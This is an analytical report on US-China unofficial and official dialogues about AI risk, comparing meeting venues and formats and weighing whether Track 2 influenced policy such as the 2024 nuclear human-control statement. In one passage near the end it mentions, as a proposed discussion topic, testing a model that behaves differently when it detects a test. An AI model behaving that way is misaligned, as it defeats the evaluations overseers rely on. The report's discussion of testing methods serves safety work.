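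Some of those countries also used the conference to call for an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites and whose head addressed the meeting. Others mentioned CERN, the European physics laboratory, as a model for joint research. Edelman says poorer countries feel they are subject to AI rules they didn't help write, and want one international body where they can raise their concerns. He doubts that such a body could keep up with the technology when national governments already struggle to.

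A UN conference is a poor place to admit weaknesses because speakers represent their institutions in public. An American who described a security flaw on stage would be disclosing it to everyone. The useful private conversations take place in the corridors, where Edelman heard the suggestion of an atomic agency for AI. UNIDIR could give two delegations a closed room, but that would be an ordinary third-country meeting held in the same building as a conference.

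Another limit is that the White House might be more suspicious of an idea that American and Chinese experts developed under the UN than of the same idea from Brookings. Trump told APEC leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, CNA reports.

### Meeting by video

The best-documented recent examples of remote meetings are official. The new US-China Board of Trade held its first meeting by video link on 13 November 2026. UDN reports that the two governments prepared their next AI exchange partly online, discussing the agenda, topics and participants in several rounds. A video call is often enough for that kind of preparation.

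Video removes the need for visas and flights, so an engineer who can't get permission to go to Geneva may still be able to join from an office in Beijing, though the engineer's employer or the authorities could forbid that too. Neither side hosts, but one side has to meet at night. In November, 8 a.m. in Washington is 9 p.m. in Beijing.

Candour suffers more on video, because participants can't know who is off camera or recording the call, and there is no dinner afterwards at which to explain what a prepared statement really meant. Video probably works best between rounds, among people who already know each other. A group that has agreed on ten terms in Singapore could draft definitions of the next ten online and keep the disputed ones for the next dinner. Video is also useful when a war scare or an epidemic stops travel, provided the participants have already swapped contact details and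 agreed to keep talking.

### Companies and testing institutes

Companies could also talk directly with each other. OpenAI and Anthropic tried this in Geneva in 2023, but the largest Chinese developers did not take part. American companies already share some safety work among themselves. Since 2024, US government laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for information that could help someone build a nuclear weapon. Anthropic and the government then developed a filter to catch dangerous requests, and they are sharing the method with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. No Chinese company belongs to the forum, although neither country would want the other's models to help a terrorist group build a nuclear weapon.

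A direct exchange would have to avoid both trade secrets and state secrets. Two companies could compare how they test for a dangerous ability without sharing their models' scores. Each would run the same harmless practice questions on its own system and report which were ambiguous or easy to cheat on, so they could improve the test. An American company would still want lawyers present. In 2026 the US government used export regulations to bar foreign nationals from accessing Anthropic's Fable 5 model, so a company might need official permission even to demonstrate a system.

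The testing institutes would make more natural partners, because their job is safety evaluation and they have no product to sell. CAISI has arrangements to test models from five major American developers, and an emerging Chinese network, the China AI Safety and Development Association, could be its counterpart. But Asia Society considers CAISI politically awkward as a formal diplomatic partner, because CAISI also assesses Chinese models and Americans sometimes cite its findings in arguments about China. A Chinese company will be less willing to explain its methods to an institute that has publicly called its model unsafe.

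Chinese participants also want any exchange to be mutual. According to Concordia AI's summary of her views, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai supports sharing evaluation methods and reports of safety incidents, but says China won't join a system of risk assessments that the United States alone has defined. Each institute could propose half of the tests to meet this objection.

State governments offer another possible route. California is home to most of the leading American developers, and Jerry McNerney, a state senator there, told Yuyuan Tantian that California could try out cooperation before Washington was ready. A state can exchange experience with Shanghai or Beijing on regulating companies, but it can't negotiate on military AI or change federal chip controls.

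### A permanent institute

Scientists from rival countries can also work for the same institute. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) opened near Vienna during the Cold War, after several years of negotiations led by McGeorge Bundy, a former US national security adviser, and Dzhermen Gvishiani, a senior Soviet science official. Organisations from 12 countries signed its charter in October 1972. The countries included the United States, the Soviet Union, both German states, Japan and Poland.

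The members were scientific bodies rather than governments. The National Academy of Sciences joined for the United States and the Academy of Sciences for the Soviet Union. This let East Germany take part before Washington had recognised it as a state, and no government had to ratify a treaty. Each member had a seat on the governing council. Gvishiani chaired the council, and the first director was Howard Raiffa, an American mathematician at Harvard. The two superpowers paid the largest contributions, in equal amounts. Austria supplied a former imperial palace at a token rent.

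The scientists worked together for months or years on problems that industrial countries shared, such as energy and water supplies, and mostly avoided military subjects. They worked in English and published their results. They later built a computer model of acid rain, which European governments used to negotiate cuts in sulphur emissions. A weekend dialogue could not have produced it, because the governments had to trust the data and the method as well as the people.

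Equal funding protected the institute from domination by either superpower but made each one hard to replace. In 1982, amid worries about Soviet spying and the loss of technology, the Reagan administration ended American government funding, and the National Academy of Sciences left. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences took over the American seat with private money. The institute still exists, and China joined in 2002.

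An institute on AI risk could copy much of this arrangement. The American and Chinese academies could found it with several others, pay equal shares and divide the top posts. The host country would have to promise visas lasting years rather than weeks, and China would have to let its researchers stay abroad that long. Funding committed for a long fixed term, along with reserves, would help the institute survive if one government withdrew.

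Computing power would be harder to arrange. The scientists of 1972 could do useful work with modest computers, whereas the most advanced AI systems cost billions of dollars to train. A joint institute couldn't afford to build such systems, and neither government would want it to. It could test other developers' models, starting with those anyone can download. Even testing requires advanced chips, and the US government would need to be satisfied that Chinese researchers weren't using the institute to get around US export controls. The founders would need to settle this with the US Commerce Department before choosing a building.

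China has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation. Xi promoted it at the 2025 APEC summit as a place to set rules for governing AI, and Chinese officials suggested basing it in Shanghai, according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. It may attract many developing countries, but China designed it and the United States rejects international regulation of AI. A research institute founded jointly by the two countries would have less ambitious aims, so Washington might find it easier to accept.

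### How the arrangements compare

The scores below are rough judgements based on these cases and on travel conditions in late 2026. "Access" means whether the right people can attend, and "authority" means how easily a meeting can lead to a decision. An ordinary Track 2 meeting in a third country is included for comparison.

| Arrangement | Access | Equality | Candour | Authority | Survival in a crisis |
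|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track 2 in a third country | Medium: Chinese engineers need approval to travel | Medium: neither side hosts, but Western money and English often dominate | High: private and deniable | Low: participants can only report back | High: neither rival can refuse the other entry |
| Official talks | Medium: officials attend, engineers may not | High: each government can refuse the terms | Low: delegates follow instructions | High: can commit governments | Low: a new president or a trade dispute can end them |
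| Alternating hosts | Low: scholars need visas in both directions | High: each side gets its turn | Medium: visitors may fear surveillance | Medium: the host's officials can drop in | Low: either government can block half the meetings |
| Track 1.5 | Medium: officials need permission | Medium: one side may send more senior people | Medium: officials stay careful | Medium: officials hear ideas directly | Low: governments can withdraw their people |
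| Beside a large conference | High: many participants are already there | Low: the host can use the occasion for its own proposals | Medium: the room is closed, but reporters are nearby | Medium: ministers are often in town | Medium: the conference continues, but foreigners may stay away |
| Scientific meeting in a smaller state | High: Singapore admits both nationalities without visas for short visits | High: the host needs good relations with both | Medium: a large group writes for publication | Low: scientists can only recommend | Medium: both rivals can put pressure on the host |
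| United Nations host | Medium: many countries come, but few engineers | High: other countries are heard too | Low: speakers are on a public stage | Low: Washington distrusts international regulation | High: the UN keeps talking to both |
| Video | High: nobody needs a visa or a flight | Medium: neither side hosts, but one works at night | Low: anyone could be recording | Medium: busy officials can join briefly | High: people who know each other can restart quickly |
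| Companies or testing institutes | Medium: the right experts exist, but may need permission | Medium: American tests are more developed | Low: participants protect secrets | Medium: companies can change their own practices | Low: either government can forbid contact |
| Permanent joint institute | Medium: staff need long visas and permission to leave | High: equal payments and shared posts | High: colleagues work together for months | Low: it can only advise | Medium: IIASA outlived the American withdrawal, but needed private money |

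## Have unofficial dialogues changed what governments do about AI?

The best candidate for such a change is the statement by Presidents Biden and Xi in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. One participant in unofficial talks says the statement could not have happened without them. The talks may well have helped, but neither government has published papers showing how it arrived at the statement, and the US government had wanted something similar since at least June 2023.

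### How to judge influence

Much of the research on transfer, the passage of ideas from a dialogue into policy, builds on that of the social psychologist Ronald Fisher, who counted changes in participants' attitudes as transfer, along with the proposals they produced. *Assessing transfer from track two diplomacy* (Çuhadar, 2009) studied four initiatives between Israelis and Palestinians on water and Jerusalem. These mostly tried to reach policy through influential people, and they affected the negotiating process more than its outcome. A negotiator who learns from a dialogue why the other side keeps rejecting an offer will negotiate differently, even if nothing from the dialogue ends up in the agreement.

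Çuhadar found one case in which a dialogue influenced an outcome. Its participants had passed on their ideas effectively, the negotiators were open to outside information, and there was political will. Uneven movement of people and ideas from the dialogues into the negotiations was a barrier to influence. The group that met in Thailand may have had this problem, since its American members briefed the Pentagon but could only hope that their Chinese counterparts were doing something similar.

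A historian has to trace an idea from the meeting to the decision. Suppose experts meet in March and propose that each government name an officer to receive warnings about AI accidents, and in October the governments agree to do so. The historian would want to know whether officials already had the idea, who told them about the meeting, and whether they used what they heard when they drafted the agreement. If the proposal and the agreement shared an unusual detail, such as a 36-hour deadline for replies, the match would probably not be a coincidence. The historian would still have to ask whether the governments would have named the officers anyway, perhaps a year later.

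Secrecy makes it difficult to trace the influence of unofficial dialogues on policy. Under the Chatham House Rule, participants can't reveal who made a proposal, and officials who adopt one have little reason to mention where they got it. Governments value Track 2 partly because it is deniable, so even a successful dialogue may leave very little evidence that it affected policy.

Much of the evidence also comes from people judging their own work. *Oslo and Its Aftermath* (Çuhadar and Dayton, 2012) draws on the reflections of Israeli and Palestinian practitioners. It reports that they share beliefs about what helps ideas reach politics, but that nobody has yet validated those beliefs. The practitioners also did little to plan how their ideas would reach politics. De Vries and Maoz say in *Tracking for peace* that researchers have rarely examined the political effects of Track 2. Their own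 study explores the experiences of Israeli-Jewish participants, so it too depends on what insiders thought they had achieved.

A dialogue's aims can also shift. The American sponsors of the US-China nuclear dialogue wanted it to lead to official talks. It did not, but its organisers still judged it worthwhile because each side had learned about the other. It is reasonable to value that, but if organisers can claim success for an agreement, for better understanding or just for continuing to meet, a dialogue can hardly fail. *Transfer from Track Two Peacebuilding to Track One Peacemaking* (Paffenholz, 2023), a report on Yemen and Syria, includes a framework for planning and assessing transfer from unofficial to official talks. Organisers who used such a framework before their first meeting would have to write down which officials they hoped to reach and what they wanted those officials to do.

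### The statement on nuclear weapons

When Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, during the APEC summit, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Dawn reported that the official Chinese summary echoed the point. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), he added that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to AI. He was more worried that two nuclear powers had been unable to agree on "basically anything" to do with AI or nuclear risk.

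The sentence covers only the decision itself. An AI system could misread radar data, warn a president of an attack that isn't happening and recommend retaliation, and a human would still make the decision. The article in War on the Rocks warns that using AI for early warning and advice could raise the risk of escalation even if no machine controls a launch.

The table shows the main public events before the statement.

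| Date | Unofficial talks | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Brookings and Tsinghua begin their dialogue | — |
| 2021 | — | China publishes a position paper on the risks of military AI; Biden and Xi agree to move towards arms control talks |
| June 2023 | — | Sullivan announces that the US will seek a global accord on human control of nuclear weapons |
| November 2023 | — | Biden and Xi agree at Woodside, California, to hold talks on AI |
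| Spring 2024 | Brookings reports that both teams think humans must make the final nuclear decision | — |
| May 2024 | Experts on military AI meet in Thailand | Officials hold AI talks in Geneva |
| September 2024 | — | China declines to endorse a text from a summit in Seoul that covers human control of nuclear weapons |
| October 2024 | — | A US memorandum forbids using AI to get around launch procedures |
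| November 2024 | — | Biden and Xi make their statement in Lima |

Jack Shanahan, the retired general who took part in the Thailand meeting, told NPR that the statement was "only possible by years of quiet dialogue at the Track Two level". The report carried by KPBS does not identify the dialogues he meant. The dates are consistent with his claim, because experts from both countries had agreed on the principle at least six months before their presidents did. The statement's wording is also close to that of Brookings' 2024 progress report, which said that humans must "maintain control over and be responsible for the final decision to use nuclear weapons". However, there are few ways to word this idea, so the similarity is weak evidence.

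Official diplomacy offers another explanation. In June 2023, Sullivan said the United States would seek a global accord barring AI from authorising the use of nuclear weapons without a human in the decision, according to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*. That November, Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) named nuclear command as a likely focus of the planned talks, though Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment doubted that the two sides were ready for a formal agreement on AI. ThePrint reported after Lima that Washington had spent months pressing Beijing to drop its resistance to nuclear arms talks. Biden had been working on arms control with China since 2021, as Delaney's *Biden and Xi agree to move toward arms control talks* reported at the time.

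The United States was also asking China for something it already required of itself. Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 barred AI from bypassing the existing procedures for launching nuclear weapons (Nover, 2024, *China says no to AI-powered nukes*). MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, argue that both countries already thought the restraint was a good idea, each for its own reasons, and that they negotiated only the timing and context of the announcement. If they are right, the statement did not change either country's nuclear policy, so neither diplomats nor Track 2 experts can take credit for changing it.

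Sullivan remembers the negotiation as harder than that. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (Sullivan, 2026), he accepts that the statement may sound like "low-hanging fruit" but denies that it was. In the Arab News version, he says that China is inherently sceptical of American risk-reduction proposals and that Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies. He has an obvious interest in the statement looking like an achievement. But his account is compatible with MacCarthy and Schonander's, because China may have intended to keep humans in control all along and still refused to say so jointly with the United States.

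It is unclear why China agreed to say it in November. A reporter in Lima pointed out that Beijing had refused the Seoul text only weeks earlier, and asked what had changed. Sullivan said he couldn't speak to China's decision-making. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had reached their common view months before Seoul, so agreement among experts was not enough to get China to sign there. Xi may have preferred a short statement with the American president to a longer text drafted by many countries. He may also have wanted something to show from his last meeting with Biden.

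Track 2 could still have had a modest effect. In the older nuclear dialogue, Chinese experts said Beijing was wary of official talks partly because it expected pressure to reveal more about its forces. Years of discussion might have persuaded Chinese officials that agreeing to a sentence about human control wasn't a first step towards inspections. That would be an example of the influence on process that Çuhadar describes. It is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that it happened.

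Government archives could probably settle the question. American drafts would show who proposed the sentence and when. Chinese papers would be more useful, because China's public position is the one that changed. A memo from Tsinghua's experts in the summer of 2024, followed by a foreign ministry paper that relied on it, would be strong evidence for Shanahan's explanation. If the Chinese papers instead show that leaders had always accepted the principle and were waiting for a good moment to announce it, MacCarthy and Schonander would have the better explanation. Historians would also have to allow for self-interested claims of influence, since Soviet scientists told their own government how influential Pugwash was when they needed its support.

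For now, it is reasonable to think that Track 2 helped, but not that the statement would have been impossible without it. The statement's later effects are also uncertain. When a reporter asked whether the Trump administration would honour it, Sullivan said he had received no assurances. The Chinese account of the leaders' meeting in September 2026 repeated the general principle of human control, which suggests that Beijing at least had not abandoned it.

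### The restoration of military contacts

Sarah Beran's account has fewer gaps, though it isn't about AI. She describes testing ideas for new military talks with China in Track 2, then negotiating over them officially. China had cut off the talks after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. Beran's team at the National Security Council wanted to know at what level they might resume and what they might cover. At Woodside in November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to restore them.

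According to the White House readout a year later, high-level military communications had resumed, along with policy talks between the defence departments, meetings on safety at sea, and contacts between regional military commanders. Beran can therefore connect particular questions raised in Track 2 to a negotiation, and that negotiation to the resumed contacts. Shanahan names a result and a series of earlier conversations, but does not say what officials took from those conversations.

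Beran was also in the government at the time, so she can describe what it did with the ideas. But she has a stake in Track 2 as the incoming president of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which runs several dialogues. She also doesn't say which ideas the Americans changed or dropped because of a Chinese response, so it is hard to know whether the meetings affected the terms or only gave Washington confidence in terms it had already chosen.

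The talks might well have resumed without Track 2. Kimmel recalls that China also pulled back from dialogue after NATO bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after one of its jets collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane in 2001. Both times the militaries eventually started talking again. Track 2 may still have shortened the break after Pelosi's visit, which would be useful.

The ideas in this case started with the US government, which used the unofficial meetings to test them. Governments may often find Track 2 more useful for testing ideas than as a source of new policy. For example, a US official who wants to propose an AI incident exercise could ask an American professor to raise it over dinner and find out whether Chinese participants object to the exercise itself or only to the Pentagon running it.

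Restoring a channel also doesn't ensure that anyone will use it. During the dispute over a Chinese balloon that crossed the United States in early 2023, the US defence secretary tried to call his Chinese counterpart on a phone line set up for crises, but the Chinese military did not connect the call.

### Did governments listen to the scientists?

The scientists' meetings known as IDAIS are easier to assess in one respect, because their demands are published. Some later government actions resemble those demands. The table compares the demands with what the American and Chinese governments have since said or done, and lists other possible causes of those statements and actions.

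| IDAIS demand | Later government action | Resemblance | Another likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting of AI incidents | US-China incident channel, agreed in September 2026 | Moderate: IDAIS wanted much wider reporting | Accidents involving AI agents that summer |
| Emergency planning | Xi's call in July 2026 for early warning and emergency response systems | Close, though a call is not yet a system | Growing concern about advanced AI among Chinese developers and officials |
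| Independent checks on advanced models before release | US orders in June 2026 that promote model evaluations | Partial: IDAIS wanted a legal duty | Anthropic's Mythos model, which found unknown software flaws |
| Red lines for AI behaviour | The leaders' general statements on human control | Weak: they list no forbidden behaviour | Separate diplomacy on nuclear weapons |
| A third of AI research budgets spent on safety | Nothing in the leaders' published statements | None | — |

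A close resemblance would not prove much either, because many other people were asking for incident reporting and model testing. The demand for a third of research budgets would be a better test, because few governments would choose that share by chance. If one did, there would be good reason to look for a connection with IDAIS. So far, though, this demand seems to have had the least effect.

Timing can also make influence unlikely. The first IDAIS statement appeared the day before the British government's AI summit in 2023. That was probably too late to change the declaration that governments endorsed there, since diplomats had presumably written most of it by then, though the statement could have affected press coverage of the summit. The proposals that IDAIS took to senior Chinese officials in Beijing in March 2024 had a better chance of influencing policy because they reached officials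 directly, but nobody has published what the officials did next.

A proposal by Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, who takes part in the dialogue with Brookings, matches the incident channel more closely than anything in the IDAIS statements. Xiao suggested on 3 September 2026 that relevant agencies in each country designate emergency contact points for AI. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, said these could later grow into a fuller crisis communication system. Within weeks the two governments had agreed on a channel.

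At a meeting with Chinese officials in New York that month, American officials proposed that the two governments notify each other about incidents, so what looks like influence may not be. The Americans may have heard the idea from American members of a Track 2 group, copied it from the Cold War hotline, or thought of it after the Hugging Face attack. Xiao could also have known that officials were considering a channel when she wrote the article. Well-connected experts hear ideas from their governments too, so an idea that appears first in Track 2 may not have started there.

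### The case against Track 2 with China, and the replies

Critics have good evidence that Chinese participants repeat state positions. In the early years of the nuclear dialogue they read out prepared points, and on Taiwan each side came to recite its position before moving on. More seriously, Santoro and Gromoll report that the Chinese experts said Beijing did not and would not seek nuclear parity with the United States, and that American fears of a "sprint" to parity were unfounded. Kimmel now thinks China appears to be racing for parity. An American who believed the assurance could have left less well informed than someone who never attended.

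But the same experts also said China might deploy a larger and more varied force if it needed to, so a careful listener would have had some warning. Chinese participants don't always follow the official line. Xiao's article criticises American sanctions and export controls, as Chinese officials do, but she also complains that Beijing has not publicly set out a clear agenda for the official AI talks, leaving the Americans to shape much of it. Even a recited position can be useful, because an official who later hears a different one will know that something has changed.

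Critics also say that dialogue helps China gather intelligence. Some former American officials reply that the United States gains intelligence too. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing, said in July 2026 that talking is "how we get visibility into where China is going" with AI. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chu also argued that cutting off contact would make it harder to understand China's vulnerabilities, let alone exploit them.

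Chu was defending official talks, but the argument also applies to unofficial ones. It gives Washington a good reason to take part but does little to reassure anyone in Beijing. If each side mainly wants to find the other's weaknesses, neither should probably send the engineers who know most about its own. Organisers can reduce this problem by choosing subjects such as testing methods, which experts can discuss without describing a particular system.

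Talks may also be a way to delay action. Kimmel describes the critics' view that China gives up very little in direct talks and benefits when long negotiations prevent changes to the status quo. The history of nuclear talks partly supports this view. Santoro and Gromoll note that the two sides committed to an official dialogue at a presidential summit in 2006 but never honoured the commitment, and the unofficial meetings went on for another 13 years.

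However, delay would do the United States much harm only if the talks held it back from doing something else, and there is little sign that they have done so in AI. In November 2026 Washington tightened its chip rules a few days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, although unofficial dialogues were active and the official one had barely begun. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* describes Beijing as the side trying to slow the dispute down. Kimmel adds that both governments can want talks without results, for example to look responsible or to have something to announce after a summit.

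A related worry is that talks replace commitments. Chinese experts told the Americans that official nuclear talks were unnecessary because the unofficial ones were working, and the article in War on the Rocks warns that negotiating confidence-building measures can become an end in itself. The two sides may also agree on words that mean different things to them. When Xi calls for AI that is "secure and controllable", he may mean protection from foreign technology as well as systems that obey their users.

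Track 2 is fairly well suited to the problem of definitions, which Brookings and Tsinghua are trying to address by writing a glossary. Official commitments have a mixed record. In 2015 Xi and President Obama agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets to help its companies compete. Kimmel calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable, partly because neither side trusted the other to judge what a hacker intended. A dialogue that produces no promises might not be much worse than one that produces a promise like this.

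MacCarthy and Schonander think the search for commitments is the wrong approach, at least for now. They want officials and technical experts to exchange methods of testing and controlling AI without making anything conditional on what the other side does. Each country would adopt whatever it found useful. At a Brookings event in October 2026, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested discussing how to test a model that behaves differently when it detects a test. An American laboratory that learned a better method from a Chinese one would use it because it worked, so nobody would need to verify that it had kept a promise. Such exchanges work only for risks that each side already wants to reduce, and would not persuade either military to give up a weapon it thought was an advantage.

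Officials can also ignore Track 2. A Chinese nuclear expert said this of Beijing, and some participants in the AI dialogues said in 2026 that the Trump administration was less engaged than earlier ones. Scott Kennedy of CSIS concedes that unofficial dialogues can't fill what he sees as a vacuum of leadership, but thinks they can gain time and help prepare for official talks. Kyle Chan, speaking at the same Brookings event as Sheehan, wanted an official dialogue because a "green light from the top in China" allows others to engage. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), a report in Chinese state media, gives prominence to Chan's remarks, which suit Beijing.

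Kennedy's defence is realistic but hard to test, because supporters can say that Track 2 helped prepare for official talks if they begin, and that the leaders weren't ready if they don't. A fairer test would be whether the earlier meetings leave officials better prepared when they start talking. The first official AI talks, in Geneva in 2024, are not encouraging. Brookings and Tsinghua had by then spent five years on the subject and had just published a suggested agenda, yet the United States sent technical experts while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. The discussion drifted into politics and trade.

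This doesn't prove that the dialogue was useless, because the participants had little control over whom their governments sent to Geneva. It does show that preparing ideas is different from preparing a meeting. In *Track 1.5/2 Security Dialogues with China*, Wheeler (2014) concluded from the nuclear talks that Americans should continue such meetings but not expect too much of them. That view is still sensible twelve years later, but it doesn't settle how many failures would justify stopping.

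### Do venue and format explain the results?

There are too few cases to tell. There are two claimed successes, one on AI and nuclear weapons and the other on military contacts. The incident channel might be a third, but nobody involved seems to have publicly credited Track 2 with it. Researchers would need many more cases, including dialogues that failed, to separate the effect of a venue from that of good timing or a willing president.

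The two claimed successes don't show a clear pattern in venue either. Brookings and Tsinghua met in neutral countries, and Shanahan's group met in Thailand. That would be evidence for meeting in third countries if either dialogue produced the nuclear statement, but it isn't certain that either did. Beran doesn't say where the meetings her team used took place. The dialogue that most clearly failed to get official talks alternated between Beijing and Hawaii, but Communist Party leaders refused the talks, and they would presumably have refused if the experts had met in Geneva instead.

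The presidents made their statement in Peru because they were there for APEC, so the location also means little. Sullivan explained that the two leaders took turns hosting, even in third countries. Biden therefore went to Xi's hotel in Lima, having received him in California the year before. This avoided a dispute about status but probably had no effect on the nuclear statement. When a reporter said the governments had obviously negotiated the statement in advance, Sullivan did not dispute this.

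Xiao considers third-country or virtual meetings essential for frank exchanges because researchers fear that taking part could make future travel harder or cause trouble for their employers. This is a good reason to think that venue affects who attends and what they say. But the talks can only affect policy if what is said reaches an official who wants to act on it, and venue has much less influence over whether that happens.

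Format may matter more. Both claimed successes involve discreet meetings with fairly direct links to government, while the only evidence that the scientists' public statements had any influence is that some government actions resemble what they called for. That would fit Çuhadar's finding that the initiatives she studied worked mainly through influential people. However, discreet dialogues might look more successful partly because their claims are harder to check. Outsiders can see when governments ignore a published demand, but they can't easily contradict a private group that claims to have influenced a decision.
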